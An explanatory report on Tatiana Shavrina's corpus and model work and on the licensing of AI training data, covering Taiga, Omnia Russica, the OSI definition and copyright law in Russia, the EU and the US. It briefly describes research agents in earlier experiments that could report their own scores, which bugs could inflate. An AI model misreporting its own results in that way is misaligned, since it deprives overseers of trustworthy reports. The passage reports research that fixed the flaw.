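# Tatiana Shavrina on open-source AI, training data and licensing

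## Who is Tatiana Shavrina, and what can be open in an AI model?

Tatiana Shavrina is a computational linguist who has built large collections of Russian text and led teams that released language models for Russian and many other languages. Both kinds of work involve deciding who may download the texts or the model, and on what terms. Developers use the common term "open-source AI" for quite different things. A language model has several parts, and a developer can publish some of them and keep the rest private.

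A corpus is a large, organised collection of texts. Linguists used corpora to study grammar and vocabulary long before anyone trained chatbots on them. A language model processes a very large amount of the same kind of material and learns to predict what comes next. Shavrina began her career using corpora to study language and moved to using them to train models.

### Career

Shavrina's personal page lists jobs and projects up to 2022. The earliest job listed is as a linguist at the Russian National Corpus, from 2011 to 2013. The corpus is a reference collection that linguists search online for examples of usage. From 2013 Shavrina was linguist and project coordinator at the General Internet-Corpus of Russian, which gathers text from blogs, social networks and online magazines. Shavrina received a bachelor's degree in theoretical and applied linguistics from Lomonosov Moscow State University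 in 2016 and a master's in computational linguistics from the Higher School of Economics, also in Moscow, in 2018. Shavrina stayed at the Higher School of Economics for doctoral study until 2021.

Shavrina moved into industry in 2017, spending a year as a data scientist at the Russian software company 1C. In 2018 Shavrina joined Sber, Russia's largest bank, which also develops AI, and led research there on language and on models that combine text with images. In 2021 Shavrina became a research project director at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow.

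The projects on the page follow the same path. Shavrina created the Taiga corpus alone in 2017, then made Omnia Russica (2018), which combined the available sources of Russian text into 33 billion words. A 2019 system took the Russian-language school-leaving exam and scored about as well as an average pupil. Russian SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with a public leaderboard, followed in 2020. Shavrina then led the teams behind ruGPT-3, ruDALL-E and mGPT.

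AIRI's *Годовой отчёт* (annual report) for 2022 lists Shavrina as a senior researcher leading two groups, one for natural language processing and one called FusionBrain. The language group built a tool for examining what models have learned about the grammar of 104 languages. It also joined the international collaboration behind BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and used the tool to assess the model. The 2023 report lists other researchers as leaders of both groups.

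The record is thinner for the years since then. The Org's online directory of company staff (*Tatiana Shavrina*) lists Shavrina as a principal machine learning engineer at Snap from 2023, leading language-model development for the company's chatbot. The entry still gives that job as current, but dated papers suggest a later move to Meta. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a February 2025 paper with Shavrina among its seventeen authors, introduced a Meta framework for testing AI systems on machine-learning research tasks. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 paper about agents that design and run machine-learning experiments, explicitly lists Shavrina's affiliation as FAIR, Meta's research laboratory.

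### Where Shavrina's views are on record

Shavrina's opinions are scattered over project pages, papers, recorded talks and a blog on a personal page. Shavrina introduces the blog as a place to link artificial intelligence with theoretical linguistics and to discuss programming errors that a linguist would spot at once, and does not mention licensing as a subject. The best index of the papers is the author page *Tatiana Shavrina* in the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of computational linguistics. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face has a profile with ten papers, including those on mGPT, BLOOM and MLGym.

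Underline, a site that hosts recordings from scientific conferences, has two speaker profiles for Shavrina. The earlier one dates from the Sberbank years and includes a talk on Russian SuperGLUE and a panel on measuring intelligence. The other is undated, and its biography describes Shavrina as "passionate about NLP, AGI and open-source" (NLP is natural language processing and AGI is artificial general intelligence). In 2022, according to AIRI, Shavrina discussed trends in AI, the copying of projects and GPT-3 on the podcast *Тренды против нормы. Tweekly*.

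A statement in a project that Shavrina made alone is good evidence of Shavrina's views at the time. A sentence in a paper with twenty-five authors is much weaker evidence of any one author's opinion, and an employer's release policy is weaker still. The phrase in the speaker biography expresses an attachment to open source, but it doesn't specify which parts of a model Shavrina thinks developers should publish, or under what licence.

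### The parts of a model

Ordinary software is open when people can get the source code and a licence permits them to reuse it. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who now directs developer policy at the code-hosting company GitHub, calls these the access element and the legal element in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. With a language model, both elements have to be considered separately for each part. A developer may publish one file with generous permissions, publish a second but forbid commercial use, and withhold a third.

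The parts come from successive stages of development. The developer first gathers texts, removes duplicates and low-quality text, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training code feeds the tokens to the model in batches. After each batch, the code measures how badly the model predicted the next token and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, slightly to reduce the error. After training, the developer saves the weights and runs evaluation code, which tests the model and computes its scores.

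Outsiders learn most from the training data. They can search it for a title or a person's name, or measure how much of it is in Tatar and how much in Russian. They can check whether it contains test questions, which would inflate the model's scores. They can also remove one kind of text and retrain the model to see what changes, but this requires the training code and, for a large model, more computing power than most universities have.

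A description of the data can range from a single sentence that mentions Wikipedia and "the web" to a full record. In Reda's example of a full record, the developer states which version of each text it used, when, how and from which website it retrieved the text, and how it split the text into tokens. Another team could then visit the same sites and assemble its own copy. Reda assumes the texts are under version control, so the old versions stay available. Most web pages, however, change or vanish, so a team that works through the same list two years later will end up with a somewhat different collection.

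With the training code, outsiders can check the method for mistakes and see which filters the developer applied. They can also run the code on their own texts, perhaps in a language the developer left out, though this produces a new model rather than a copy of the original.

When people download a model, most of them download its weights. With the weights and the short program needed to run them, users can run the model on their own machines without sending any text to the company that made it. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, and users can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts so that it does a particular job better. Researchers and users can do all of this without the original training data.

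A novelist who wants to know whether a certain book was in a model's training data could find out with a text search, given access to the data. The weights alone can't settle the question, because they are numbers built up from a huge number of tiny adjustments, with no record of which texts caused them. The novelist can give the model the opening of a chapter and see whether it continues word for word. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, but perhaps only as a quotation in reviews or on fan sites. A failure to continue proves nothing, since models do not memorise most of what they process. Statistical tests can compare how well the model predicts the passage with how well it predicts similar passages that cannot have been in its training data, but these give a probability at best.

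Evaluation code matters because a score depends heavily on the procedure used to produce it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues showed this in their work on research agents. Earlier agents seemed to get worse when they ran for longer, and researchers attributed this to overfitting, in which a system becomes too closely adapted to the data used to check it. In those experiments, agents could report their own scores, programming errors could inflate the results, and a weak solution could win through a lucky random division of the data. The team divided the data once, hid the answers from the agents and did the scoring in a separate environment. Performance then kept improving with more time, and the team concluded that noise in the evaluation had caused the earlier decline. An outsider has little chance of finding such a fault without the code or a very exact description of it.

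Plenty of research needs none of these parts. Researchers can still test a closed model, one that a company offers only through a product or programming interface. Nathani and colleagues tested closed models such as GPT-4o on the same tasks as Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had released, and AIRA2 runs on Google's closed Gemini models. But researchers who use a closed model depend on the company, which can change or withdraw it and make the experiment impossible to repeat.

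### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after more than two years of work. The definition is meant to give people the same freedoms with AI that they have with open-source software: to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, all without asking permission.

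To qualify, a developer has to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that preserve those freedoms. The OSI requires "data information" rather than the training data itself. This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It includes a full description of all the training data, even data the developer cannot share, with its origin and how it was selected and filtered. The developer must also list the training data that is publicly available or that others supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

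Releasing only the weights therefore falls short. In *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a white paper written in partnership with the OSI, Alek Tarkowski (2025) notes that many models called "open source" are more precisely "open weight" models. Tarkowski puts Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral in this group, and contrasts them with projects that aim for a stronger standard, such as BLOOM and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

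Critics think the OSI asks for too little. They point out that programmers need source code to understand a program and rebuild it after a change, and that data fills much of that role for a language model. Someone who wants to remove a group of texts and retrain, or to find out why a model repeats a particular falsehood, needs the texts themselves, not just a description. "Substantially equivalent" is also a loose test, because two models can get the same scores and still differ in which books they have memorised. A developer could also keep the most valuable part of a collection private, describe it well, and still use the label.

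Copyright is the main obstacle, since it often bars developers from republishing the texts. Privacy is another. A hospital may be able to train a model on patients' records but could hardly post them online. Reda, writing about an earlier draft with the same approach to data, doubted that a definition requiring full datasets would matter in practice, because so few models could meet it.

That is a good reason for not demanding every dataset, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about what outsiders can check. If the developer trained on a public collection of books, the OSI's rules require the developer to name it, and the novelist can get it and search it. But if the novelist's book came from a private archive that the developer cannot share, the novelist gets a description of the archive and has to take the developer's word for the rest.

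Tarkowski still treated version 1.0 as the current text in January 2025, and wrote that uncertainty remained about the standard for open-source models. The white paper leaves the definition as it is and discusses ways to get more data shared, including data trusts and cooperatives for data that can't simply be published. It also mentions a rival approach, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades releases by the parts they include, so a model released with its weights and data can get a different grade from one released with only its weights.

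Shavrina was using the label "open-source" well before the OSI defined it for AI. Shavrina's personal page applies it to Taiga, a corpus, and to the links to the models ruGPT-3, ruDALL-E and mGPT, all of which date from between 2017 and 2022. Because the OSI had no definition for AI then, a reader can't tell from the label alone which parts were available or what anyone was allowed to do with them.

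## Why did Shavrina want whole corpora to be downloadable?

By 2017 several collections of Russian web text ran to billions of words, but most of their makers only let the public search them, not download them. A search for a word or a grammatical pattern returned a count and some example sentences. Shavrina thought this restriction misled linguists and was nearly useless to people building language software, and she made Taiga as a corpus that anyone could download whole.

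The case for downloadable corpora appears in two places. In *To the Methodology of Corpus Construction for Machine Learning*, Shavrina and Shapovalova (2017) set out requirements for a corpus meant for machine learning rather than linguistic search. The mission statement on the Taiga corpus's website, which is unsigned and uses "we" throughout, repeats and extends them. Shavrina claims on a personal page to be the corpus's sole creator, but Taiga's main page also names Yana Kurmachova as a creator and Olga Lyashevskaya as supervisor. The mission statement is therefore good evidence of a position Shavrina shared, though perhaps not of Shavrina's exact wording.

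### What a search box hides

Linguists usually give a word's frequency in instances per million words, to compare corpora of different sizes. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million words of poetry and 400 million words of news, and a word occurs 900 times in the poetry and 100 times in the news. The search box shows 1,000 hits in 500 million words, or 2 per million, but the rate is 9 per million in the poetry and 0.25 in the news. In a corpus with the proportions reversed, the same word would occur 7.25 times per million. A linguist who compared the two totals might think the word had become more popular, when only the mixture of texts had changed.

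The makers of Taiga called this a "statistical black box". They wrote that someone who gets a count from such a corpus can check it against other corpora or other words, but both checks are laborious. More often the person relies on intuition.

Researchers at the General Internet-Corpus of Russian, where Shavrina also worked, had made a similar complaint four years earlier. In *Corpus as language*, Belikov, Kopylov and colleagues (2013) looked up the verb *okuchivat'*, which literally means to heap earth around plants and is slang for working on a person for gain. The gardening sense made up 65% of the 142 instances in literary magazines that the team had gathered automatically. It made up only 45% of the 42 instances in the fiction of the Russian National Corpus, partly because that corpus had so many thrillers. In another case, a single memoir, added after a researcher had finished counting,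 raised the number of inflected instances of one place name by 40%.

Web search engines were worse. In August 2011 the Russian search engine Yandex gave Belikov and colleagues 136 million results for one form of the word "Ukraine" and 310 million for a phrase containing that form. A phrase can't appear on more pages than a word it contains.

Their remedy, however, was to label the texts rather than let everyone download them. Corpus makers would label each text by features such as genre and region, so that a search tool could break down any result by those labels. In the invented example, the tool would immediately show the 9 and the 0.25. It could also show whether the difference was bigger than chance would produce. If the word were equally common in both kinds of text, about 200 of its 1,000 instances would be in the poetry, but 900 are.

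So a better search interface can solve the black-box problem, provided users trust the labels. Downloading the corpus lets them check the labels, find duplicates the makers missed and divide the texts in ways the makers never thought of. That is a real advantage, but a modest one for a linguist who wants to know how common a word is.

The argument is much stronger for developers. A program that learns grammar or predicts words needs a large amount of continuous text, which a search box can't supply. Shavrina and Shapovalova noted that the General Internet-Corpus held billions of words but offered only 2 million for download. In *An exhaustive list of open-source corpora for Russian*, an August 2018 blog post, Shavrina wrote that the Russian National Corpus offered 1 million on request. Each team that needed more had to crawl the same websites, strip out the formatting and remove the duplicates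 itself.

Without information about its texts, a corpus is just as opaque whether people download it or use a search tool. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made raw text available in bulk. Shavrina's list put it at 541 terabytes, with duplicates and unclear sources and dates. The makers of Taiga had a similar complaint about a cleaner multilingual set that grew out of a 2017 parsing competition. They thought it very good for training parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, but inconvenient for linguistic analysis because it had too little information about genres and authors.

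Taiga's makers refused to provide a search interface and suggested that a set of Python functions could replace it. This suited developers but not linguists who do not program, even though the project's stated aim was to change how people do corpus research on Russian. Piperski (2020), in *Russian language and corpus diversity*, examined a sample of papers from 2019 and found that scholars, especially theoretical linguists, tended to ignore web corpora, partly because these were, or seemed, hard to use.

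The Russian National Corpus still defends its search interface as useful in itself. Users can find the earliest instance of the word for television (1915), or list the verbs that Russians repeat three times in a row. They can do this because linguists have annotated the texts, and a plain download doesn't include these search tools.

### The five principles

The mission statement lists five principles for a modern web corpus. The first is open source, which to the makers of Taiga meant that people may use the material as they like, change it, add to it and publish the result. They expected users to produce things the makers had no time for, such as a frequency dictionary for a single genre.

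The second is big data, with a minimum of 10 million words. This minimum is low because most words are rare. The colloquial verb *skostit'*, "to knock off", occurs about once per 50 million words in one large collection of Russian social-network posts, so a researcher who wanted 100 examples would need about 5 billion words.

The makers added that for many applications, doubling the training data improves quality more than developing a more complicated algorithm. They took this from Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research, who in 2001 trained programs on up to a billion words of English to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Accuracy kept rising as the amount of text grew, and simple methods trained on more text overtook better methods trained on less. The claim suits this task because ordinary text already contains the right answers, as it does for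 predicting the next word. More raw text helps less where people must label every example by hand.

Shavrina and Shapovalova planned a full version of 500 million words, which they expected could match larger but less accurate collections if it was well balanced.

This is why the third principle, clear data, matters as much as the second. A corpus should have few annotation errors and complete information about each text, so that users can separate the genres and see how much of each there is.

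The fourth principle is coverage of linguistic variation. In the 2017 paper it was called representativeness, the traditional word for how well a corpus mirrors the language as a whole. The mission statement instead uses a term from Belikov and colleagues, who thought the older idea made no sense. They argued that if Russians write a thousand dating advertisements for every police report, nobody should want a corpus with the same ratio.

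The fifth is "solvability in a given metric", which means that the corpus must contain whatever a particular task needs. A program that guesses who wrote a text needs texts with authors' names, and one that rates difficulty needs texts with difficulty ratings. Taiga therefore includes the popular-science magazine N+1, whose editors grade the difficulty of their articles. Some of Taiga's social-media texts include the writer's age, gender, city and education.

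Taiga's makers applied this principle loosely in at least one case. To help people train fake-news detectors, they added 150,000 tokens from Panorama, a satirical site similar to The Onion, and suggested using the corpus's other news sources as examples of reliable news. A detector trained this way may learn to recognise Panorama's style, and could then miss a false report written in the style of a news agency.

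### What was in Taiga

Taiga grew quickly. In 2017, Shavrina and Shapovalova counted about 290 million words from eight sources. The mission statement, which is undated but cites their paper, gives a figure of 480 million words from 11 sites. Taiga's main page, also undated, gives about 5 billion words, and Shavrina's list of August 2018 gives 6.5 billion tokens. Corpus linguists normally count punctuation marks as tokens, so the last two figures may describe much the same collection.

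The corpus was available for download according to the 2017 paper, "on request" according to the 2018 list, and "now open for downloading" according to an undated item on the project's news page. Anyone who has to request a copy depends on the corpus's makers, and the first principle was supposed to end that dependence.

According to the main page, 77% of the 5 billion words are literary texts from 33 magazines and 19% are amateur poetry. News from four popular sites makes up 2%, and the remaining 2% includes popular science and social networks.

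The principle of coverage asks for unbiased proportions within "each separate resource", not across the whole language, and Shavrina's method was to take all of each chosen website. A corpus that is one-fifth amateur verse can therefore still satisfy the principle, though hardly anyone's daily reading has that proportion. A user can also correct the mixture. News makes up two per cent of the 5 billion words, which is 100 million words, so a linguist can compare it with an equal amount of poetry. This is only possible because the texts are labelled and the user has all of them.

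Rebalancing can't add kinds of text that Taiga lacks, though. The corpus has almost no contracts, office emails or private letters, and almost no ordinary conversation except as imitated in film subtitles. Many developers also won't rebalance it at all. A model trained on Taiga as it stands would get 96% of its Russian from literary magazines and amateur poets, and would probably write poor business letters. The mission statement's hope for a corpus that is "not biased" was unrealistic for this collection, but Taiga meets the more limited aim of letting users see its biases.

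### Omnia Russica

Size was the priority for Shavrina's next corpus, the 33-billion-word Omnia Russica. She worked on it with Vladimír Benko, a Slovak linguist who had built a family of web corpora called Aranea. They merged existing collections so that researchers could stop repeating one another's work. Benko's Russian web corpus supplied about 25 billion of the words, Taiga 4.5 billion, Common Crawl 3 billion and the Russian Wikipedia half a billion. In May 2019 they were still collecting the Common Crawl part.

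The headline figure somewhat overstates the size, because Benko's corpus shrinks from 25 billion to just under 20 billion without repeated sentences and paragraphs. A bigger problem is that three-quarters of the merged corpus came from Aranea, which Shavrina and Shapovalova had listed two years earlier among the corpora that start from an unbalanced set of links and are statistically a black box. Benko's corpus had since become downloadable, which answered one complaint, but early versions of the crawling software had not saved all the information about each page. As a result, it was much harder to find out who wrote a text in Omnia Russica than in Taiga, though Omnia Russica was much better for finding rare words.

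Shavrina and Benko kept each part's existing labels, so users who cared about genre could still go to the Taiga portion. Taiga's makers had rejected a search box, but Shavrina and Benko planned to offer online search alongside the download, using NoSketch Engine, a free program for searching corpora.

It may have been the only practical way for many people to get access. PyPI's *Links to russian corpora, functions for loading and parsing*, a page in the main archive of Python software, lists Omnia Russica as a manual download of 490 gigabytes, which would fill the disk of many laptops. The entry gives the contents as Taiga, Wikipedia and Benko's corpus, without Common Crawl.

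### What other people did with the texts

The best evidence for Shavrina's argument is a treebank that could not have been built if Taiga had only been searchable. A treebank is a collection of sentences, each shown as a tree in which every word depends on another. A team at the Higher School of Economics, led by Lyashevskaya, took sentences from Taiga, parsed them automatically, corrected the output by hand and published the result as part of Universal Dependencies, an international project that annotates the grammar of many languages under a single scheme.

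The first version of Universal Dependencies' *UD Russian Taiga* had about 20,000 tokens, according to Taiga's news page. It now has 1,758,937 tokens in 121,967 sentences. The team mainly wanted blogs and social media, which other Russian treebanks lacked. Taiga had comparatively little of this material, so the team also used texts from two competitions for Russian parsers. The team had to copy, alter and republish the sentences, and the first principle asks makers to permit all three.

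Shavrina also used the corpus for research. *Genre Classification Problem* (Shavrina, 2019) uses Taiga's genre labels to study which features of a text distinguish one genre from another.

Other reuse supports the argument less clearly. Andrey Kutuzov used Taiga to train word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word by the words that tend to appear near it, and published them on the website RusVectores. But the same site, according to Shavrina's list, also offered vectors from the Russian National Corpus and the General Internet-Corpus, neither of which let the public download its full texts. The keepers of a closed corpus can evidently share useful products made from it, though outsiders are limited to the products that someone with access has chosen to make.

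The Russian National Corpus has since gone part of the way towards a full download. RusVectores' *Russian diachronic corpora* announced the first online publication of its raw texts, which for many years people could only search. The Russian National Corpus's *Offline versions of the RNC* puts the release at 250 million words, in three files that cover 1700–1916, 1918–1991 and 1992–2016. Applicants must sign a licence agreement. Because of copyright, the sentences are in random order and aren't labelled by text or genre. Linguists can therefore compare the three periods but can't separate poetry from news. The files can be used to train word vectors, but a language model trained on them couldn't learn how one sentence leads to the next.

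## Who holds the rights to the texts in these corpora?

The Russian National Corpus scrambles the sentences in its downloads because of copyright, whereas the makers of the Taiga corpus released complete texts. Taiga's mission statement requires texts to come "from open sources only", and its main page gives the licence as CC BY-SA 3.0. This licence lets anyone copy, change, share and sell the material if they credit the authors and release adapted versions on the same terms.

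"Open sources" here seems to mean websites that anyone can read. Text on these sites is openly accessible, but it is openly licensed only if the rights holder has given everyone permission to copy, change and share it. Wikipedia's text is both, because its writers agree to CC BY-SA when they save an edit. A short story on a magazine's website is usually only openly accessible, because the author has let people read it but not republish it.

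A compiler can't supply the missing permission. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) separate the rights in a collection from the rights in its parts. People who select and arrange texts may own rights in the arrangement and can license those, but each text still belongs to its author. Article 1260 of the Russian Civil Code similarly lets compilers exercise their own copyright only if they respect the rights of the authors they include. Baack and colleagues give the example of Dolma, a training set widely thought to be openly licensed because the collection has an open licence, although the texts inside it do not.

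Taiga's licence is therefore valid for what its makers created, such as the selection and the grammatical annotation. It covers the texts only as far as the makers had permission to license them, and neither the main page nor the mission statement mentions any permissions. The records that come with the texts generally have fields for title, author, date and a link to the original, but none for a licence. Universal Dependencies says that master's students collected Taiga as part of their course. It seems unlikely that students negotiated with 33 literary magazines, though the makers may have had agreements they didn't mention.

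Few of the texts can be old enough to be out of copyright. The makers wanted to document modern Russian, which they defined as the language of speakers under 60, and copyright in Russia generally lasts 70 years after the author's death.

### A story, a subtitle and a post

A writer normally owns the copyright in a magazine story, unless the magazine bought it or took an exclusive licence. Either the writer or the magazine could object that Taiga's makers copied the whole story and put it online. They would be unlikely to pursue a linguist who downloaded it to count verbs. A publisher who relied on Taiga's licence and printed the story in an anthology would be at much greater legal risk, because the writer never agreed to that licence.

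Someone has since posted a large set of Taiga's amateur fiction on Hugging Face under the same CC BY-SA label, but without the accompanying information about each text. That information included the writers' names, so the new copy doesn't credit them, although the licence requires it. In *Building Public Data for LLMs*, a talk about the work of the research group EleutherAI, Stella Biderman calls re-uploading data under a wrong licence "data laundering" and notes that it is often innocent.

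A film subtitle may involve several rights holders. The screenwriter usually transfers the rights to the dialogue to a producer. Whoever translates it into Russian owns the translation but needs the producer's permission to publish it. Taiga's main page calls its subtitles "open-source", but their records give only an identifier, a film title, a language and a file path, so anyone who wanted permission would have to find the translator without knowing their name.

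For social-media posts, privacy matters more than copyright. Many posts are too short or ordinary for copyright to protect, but Taiga labels some with personal details such as age and gender, and a search for an unusual sentence may lead to the writer's account. A writer who can be identified this way could object under Russia's personal data law. Even if the writer had granted a Creative Commons licence, it would not remove that objection, because it covers copyright, not consent to the use of personal details. Linguists can use the same details to study how teenagers write or how usage differs between cities.

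Omnia Russica has the same problems on a larger scale. Only one of its four sources, the Russian Wikipedia, is openly licensed by all its writers, and it makes up a tiny share of the corpus.

### The books from Librusec

Shavrina also helped to organise a 2017 competition for programs that label Russian words with their part of speech and grammatical form. *MorphoRuEval-2017* (Sorokin, Shavrina and colleagues, 2017) lists the plain texts that the organisers gave the teams: 30 million words from the blogging site LiveJournal, 30 million from Facebook, Twitter and the Russian network VKontakte, and 300 million, five-sixths of the total, from Librusec. In her 2018 list of "open-source" corpora, Shavrina repeats these figures and does not comment on the rights in the books.

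Librusec is a shadow library, a website that distributes books without the rights holders' permission. Ilya Larin, who lives in Ecuador, launched it in 2007. In the site's rules, its operators call it a pirate library, oppose copyright laws and ask people not to use it where that would be illegal. Some of the 300 million words may come from classics out of copyright, but the organisers gave no breakdown.

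It is unclear whether the organisers put a licence on the books at all. Sorokin and colleagues wrote that the "resulting text collections" were available under CC BY-NC-SA 3.0, a share-alike licence that forbids commercial use. That sentence directly follows a description of converting the annotated texts to a single format, so it may refer only to those texts. A companion article supports this narrower reading. In the abstract of *Text collections for evaluation of Russian morphological taggers*, Lyashevskaya, Bocharov and colleagues (2017) name four annotated sources, leave out Librusec, and then give the same licence. The answer hardly matters for a novelist whose book was in the set, because the organisers either licensed a book they didn't own or distributed it with no licence.

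The non-commercial condition causes a separate problem in the Taiga treebank, which also draws on MorphoRuEval. The treebank's license, CC BY-SA 4.0, allows commercial use. Some of the same linguists worked on both projects and may have been free to relicense their own annotation, but they could not relicense sentences written by bloggers.

Other researchers used Librusec too. The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists a copy of 301,871 texts from the site, prepared for a different Russian language-technology workshop. People in Russia had long shared books online this way. Lib.ru, a free library that Maksim Moshkow created in 1994, posted books that readers uploaded and took them down if the author asked. This violated Russian copyright law, but nobody objected for more than ten years, and many authors thought it helped sell their printed books.

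Shavrina's list and the Taiga pages fit that culture, in which a text counted as open if people could obtain it. They don't cover what a compiler owes to authors. They date from when Shavrina was building corpora, so they are poor evidence of Shavrina's current views on copyright.

### What Russian law allows

The compilers of the Russian National Corpus sought permission first, and publishers usually supplied the modern books, magazines and newspapers and permitted their use, according to the project's *The Main Corpus*. The main corpus has 389 million words, about a thirteenth of Taiga's total. Even with permission, the compilers limit what they share. One Russian National Corpus download contains twelve works of fiction in many languages, including *The Da Vinci Code*, with the paragraphs in random order so that nobody can read the books.

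The corpus's keepers cite Article 1274 of the Civil Code, which allows some free use of published works for science and education. People may quote a work without permission or payment if they name the author and source and quote only as much as their purpose justifies. The corpus's terms therefore let users take examples of a word or construction but not treat the material as texts to read or copy. A paper with ten example sentences easily fits this rule, but a download of complete poems and stories is very hard to describe as quotation.

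Website owners may also hold rights. Under Article 1334, a person who spends substantial money or effort on a database has a right to stop others from extracting much of its content. This right is separate from any copyright in the individual texts. A magazine archive or a social network might qualify. Taiga might too, in which case its makers could properly license that right to others.

Russian law permits open licences. Under Article 1286.1, rights holders can offer standard terms that anyone accepts by using the work. In a student conference paper, *Содержание и объем понятия открытой лицензии* (the content and scope of the concept of an open licence), Yana Mazitova (2024) explains that a user who breaks those terms infringes the exclusive right itself. But the article helps only when the person offering the licence holds the rights.

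In 2026 the Russian parliament passed a bill with an exception for AI training. The State Duma adopted it on 8 July and the upper house on 17 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federation Council adopted Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Its main starting date is 1 September 2026. The law firm Denuo, in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the exception as narrow, covering only short-term copying in computer memory to train "sovereign" or "national" models. These are two official statuses for models with at least a billion parameters from Russian-controlled developers. The developer must have obtained its copy lawfully, unless the work is publicly available or open to analysis without technical restrictions. The bill doesn't mention payment, so Denuo expects the use to be free. The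 personal data law still applies in full.

This exception would do little for a corpus like Taiga. It would allow short-term copying in memory but not posting the texts for others to download, and it wouldn't help a student training a small grammar parser. It might do more for users of Librusec. A developer could train on a pirated novel that isn't behind a paywall if "publicly available" includes works that someone else posted without permission, but not if only the rights holder can make a work publicly available.

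### Europe and the United States

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, the computational analysis of texts. Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out.

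For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) conducted eight interviews with people from European projects, most of which were building open models. The Polish project PLLUM consisted entirely of research institutions and could have used Article 3. It chose Article 4 because the model was also meant for businesses, so it had to respect opt-outs. Opt-outs have no standard form. Some websites put them in robots.txt, a file of instructions for web crawlers, and others include them in their terms of use. One interviewee said that filtering out texts with written opt-out notices would use a significant part of the project's computing budget.

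Neither exception gives developers a clear right to share what they copy. According to Reda, the exceptions allow reproducing a work but not making it available online. Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe the waste this causes in the HPLT project. The project spent 6 million euros cleaning web text in 200 languages, and its researchers still don't know whether they may share the resulting 50 terabytes. A European team could therefore train a model on openly accessible magazine stories whose owners hadn't opted out, but it would need permission to publish those stories as a corpus.

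The United States has no specific exception, and its courts decide case by case whether a use is "fair". In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. Meta had also downloaded books from shadow libraries. These trial-court rulings don't bind other judges. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that kept the Librusec texts could be liable even if training on them was lawful.

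### Should developers need permission?

Reda argues for broad access partly because little text would remain without it. No comprehensive register records who owns what, and a work can be out of copyright in one country and protected in another. The first Mickey Mouse film is out of copyright in the United States, but a treaty of 1892 still protects it in Germany. A team that published only texts it believed to be out of copyright would still make mistakes. Another reason Reda objects to requiring full datasets for open models is that only developers of closed models could then use the copyright exceptions for text and data mining.

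Limited access to text affects smaller languages most. Interviewees told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that open models in these languages would stay weaker than large companies' models unless developers could get recent, good-quality text.

Russian publishers replied that developers can pay. Business Magazine's *Media Outlets Fight to Protect Copyrights in AI Training Materials* (2026) reports that Kommersant, Komsomolskaya Pravda and others wanted to keep their copyright and their licensing agreements. Komsomolskaya Pravda is one of Taiga's news sources. In *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization*, the legal scholar Sukhanov (2026) likewise argued that an earlier version of the bill gave developers too much freedom to use protected works without a contract.

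Some developers do make such agreements. The Dutch project GPT-NL shares revenue with publishers according to how much text they contributed and how much of it the project used. But negotiations are slow. In Slovenia, developers took two years to reach an agreement with the national library over its copyrighted works. This approach works best for publishers with large archives and lawyers. Nobody could negotiate separately with every amateur poet in Taiga, and a deal with the poets' website would help only if the poets had given it the right to license their work.

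### Training on cleared text

Developers can avoid some of these disputes by using texts whose owners have already agreed to their use. Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova (2023), in *Accessible Russian large language models*, tried this with instruction data, the sample requests and answers that teach a model to follow instructions. They translated open English collections into Russian and fine-tuned several models on them. The results were comparable to those from Saiga, a Russian dataset with a restrictive licence. This is encouraging for instruction data, which people can write or translate specifically for training. It doesn't show that developers can do without unlicensed books and websites, because the team started from models such as LLaMA and ruGPT-3.5, which others had already trained on far more text.

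Common Pile is a better test because it replaces that earlier, much larger body of text. EleutherAI and its partners spent more than two years collecting 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed material. Biderman reports that small models trained on it matched or beat models trained on two popular collections with unlicensed text, but fell short of those trained on FineWeb-Edu, the strongest collection in the comparison. Larger, 7-billion-parameter models trained on one to two trillion tokens performed about as well as older models of similar size and training. The newer Qwen 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, did better. The French company Pleias has also trained open models on its own collection, Common Corpus, and acknowledges that they are less capable than models trained on proprietary data.

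Confirming the rights to a text takes a lot of checking. On YouTube, Biderman's team found whole episodes of *Sailor Moon* that uploaders had marked as openly licensed. The team then limited itself to more than 1,000 hand-picked channels that post their own material. It considered only US law. Most of its public-domain books date from before 1928, so a model trained on them may pick up the prejudices of the period.

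Even a genuine open licence can put developers off. GPT-NL left out Wikipedia because its lawyers couldn't rule out that a share-alike licence on the texts would also apply to the model. A cautious company might avoid Taiga for the same reason, even if every author in it had agreed to CC BY-SA.

Common Pile's minimum record for each document is its owner, its licence and a link to the original. Taiga has an author and a link for many of its texts, so someone wanting to clear the rights to part of the corpus could at least start by writing to the authors.

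## How open were the models, and what is the case for releasing them?

Shavrina led the teams behind ruGPT-3, which continues Russian text; ruDALL-E, which generates images from Russian descriptions; and mGPT, which generates text in 61 languages. Anyone can download weights from all three projects, but the teams did not announce the release of the complete training data for any of them.

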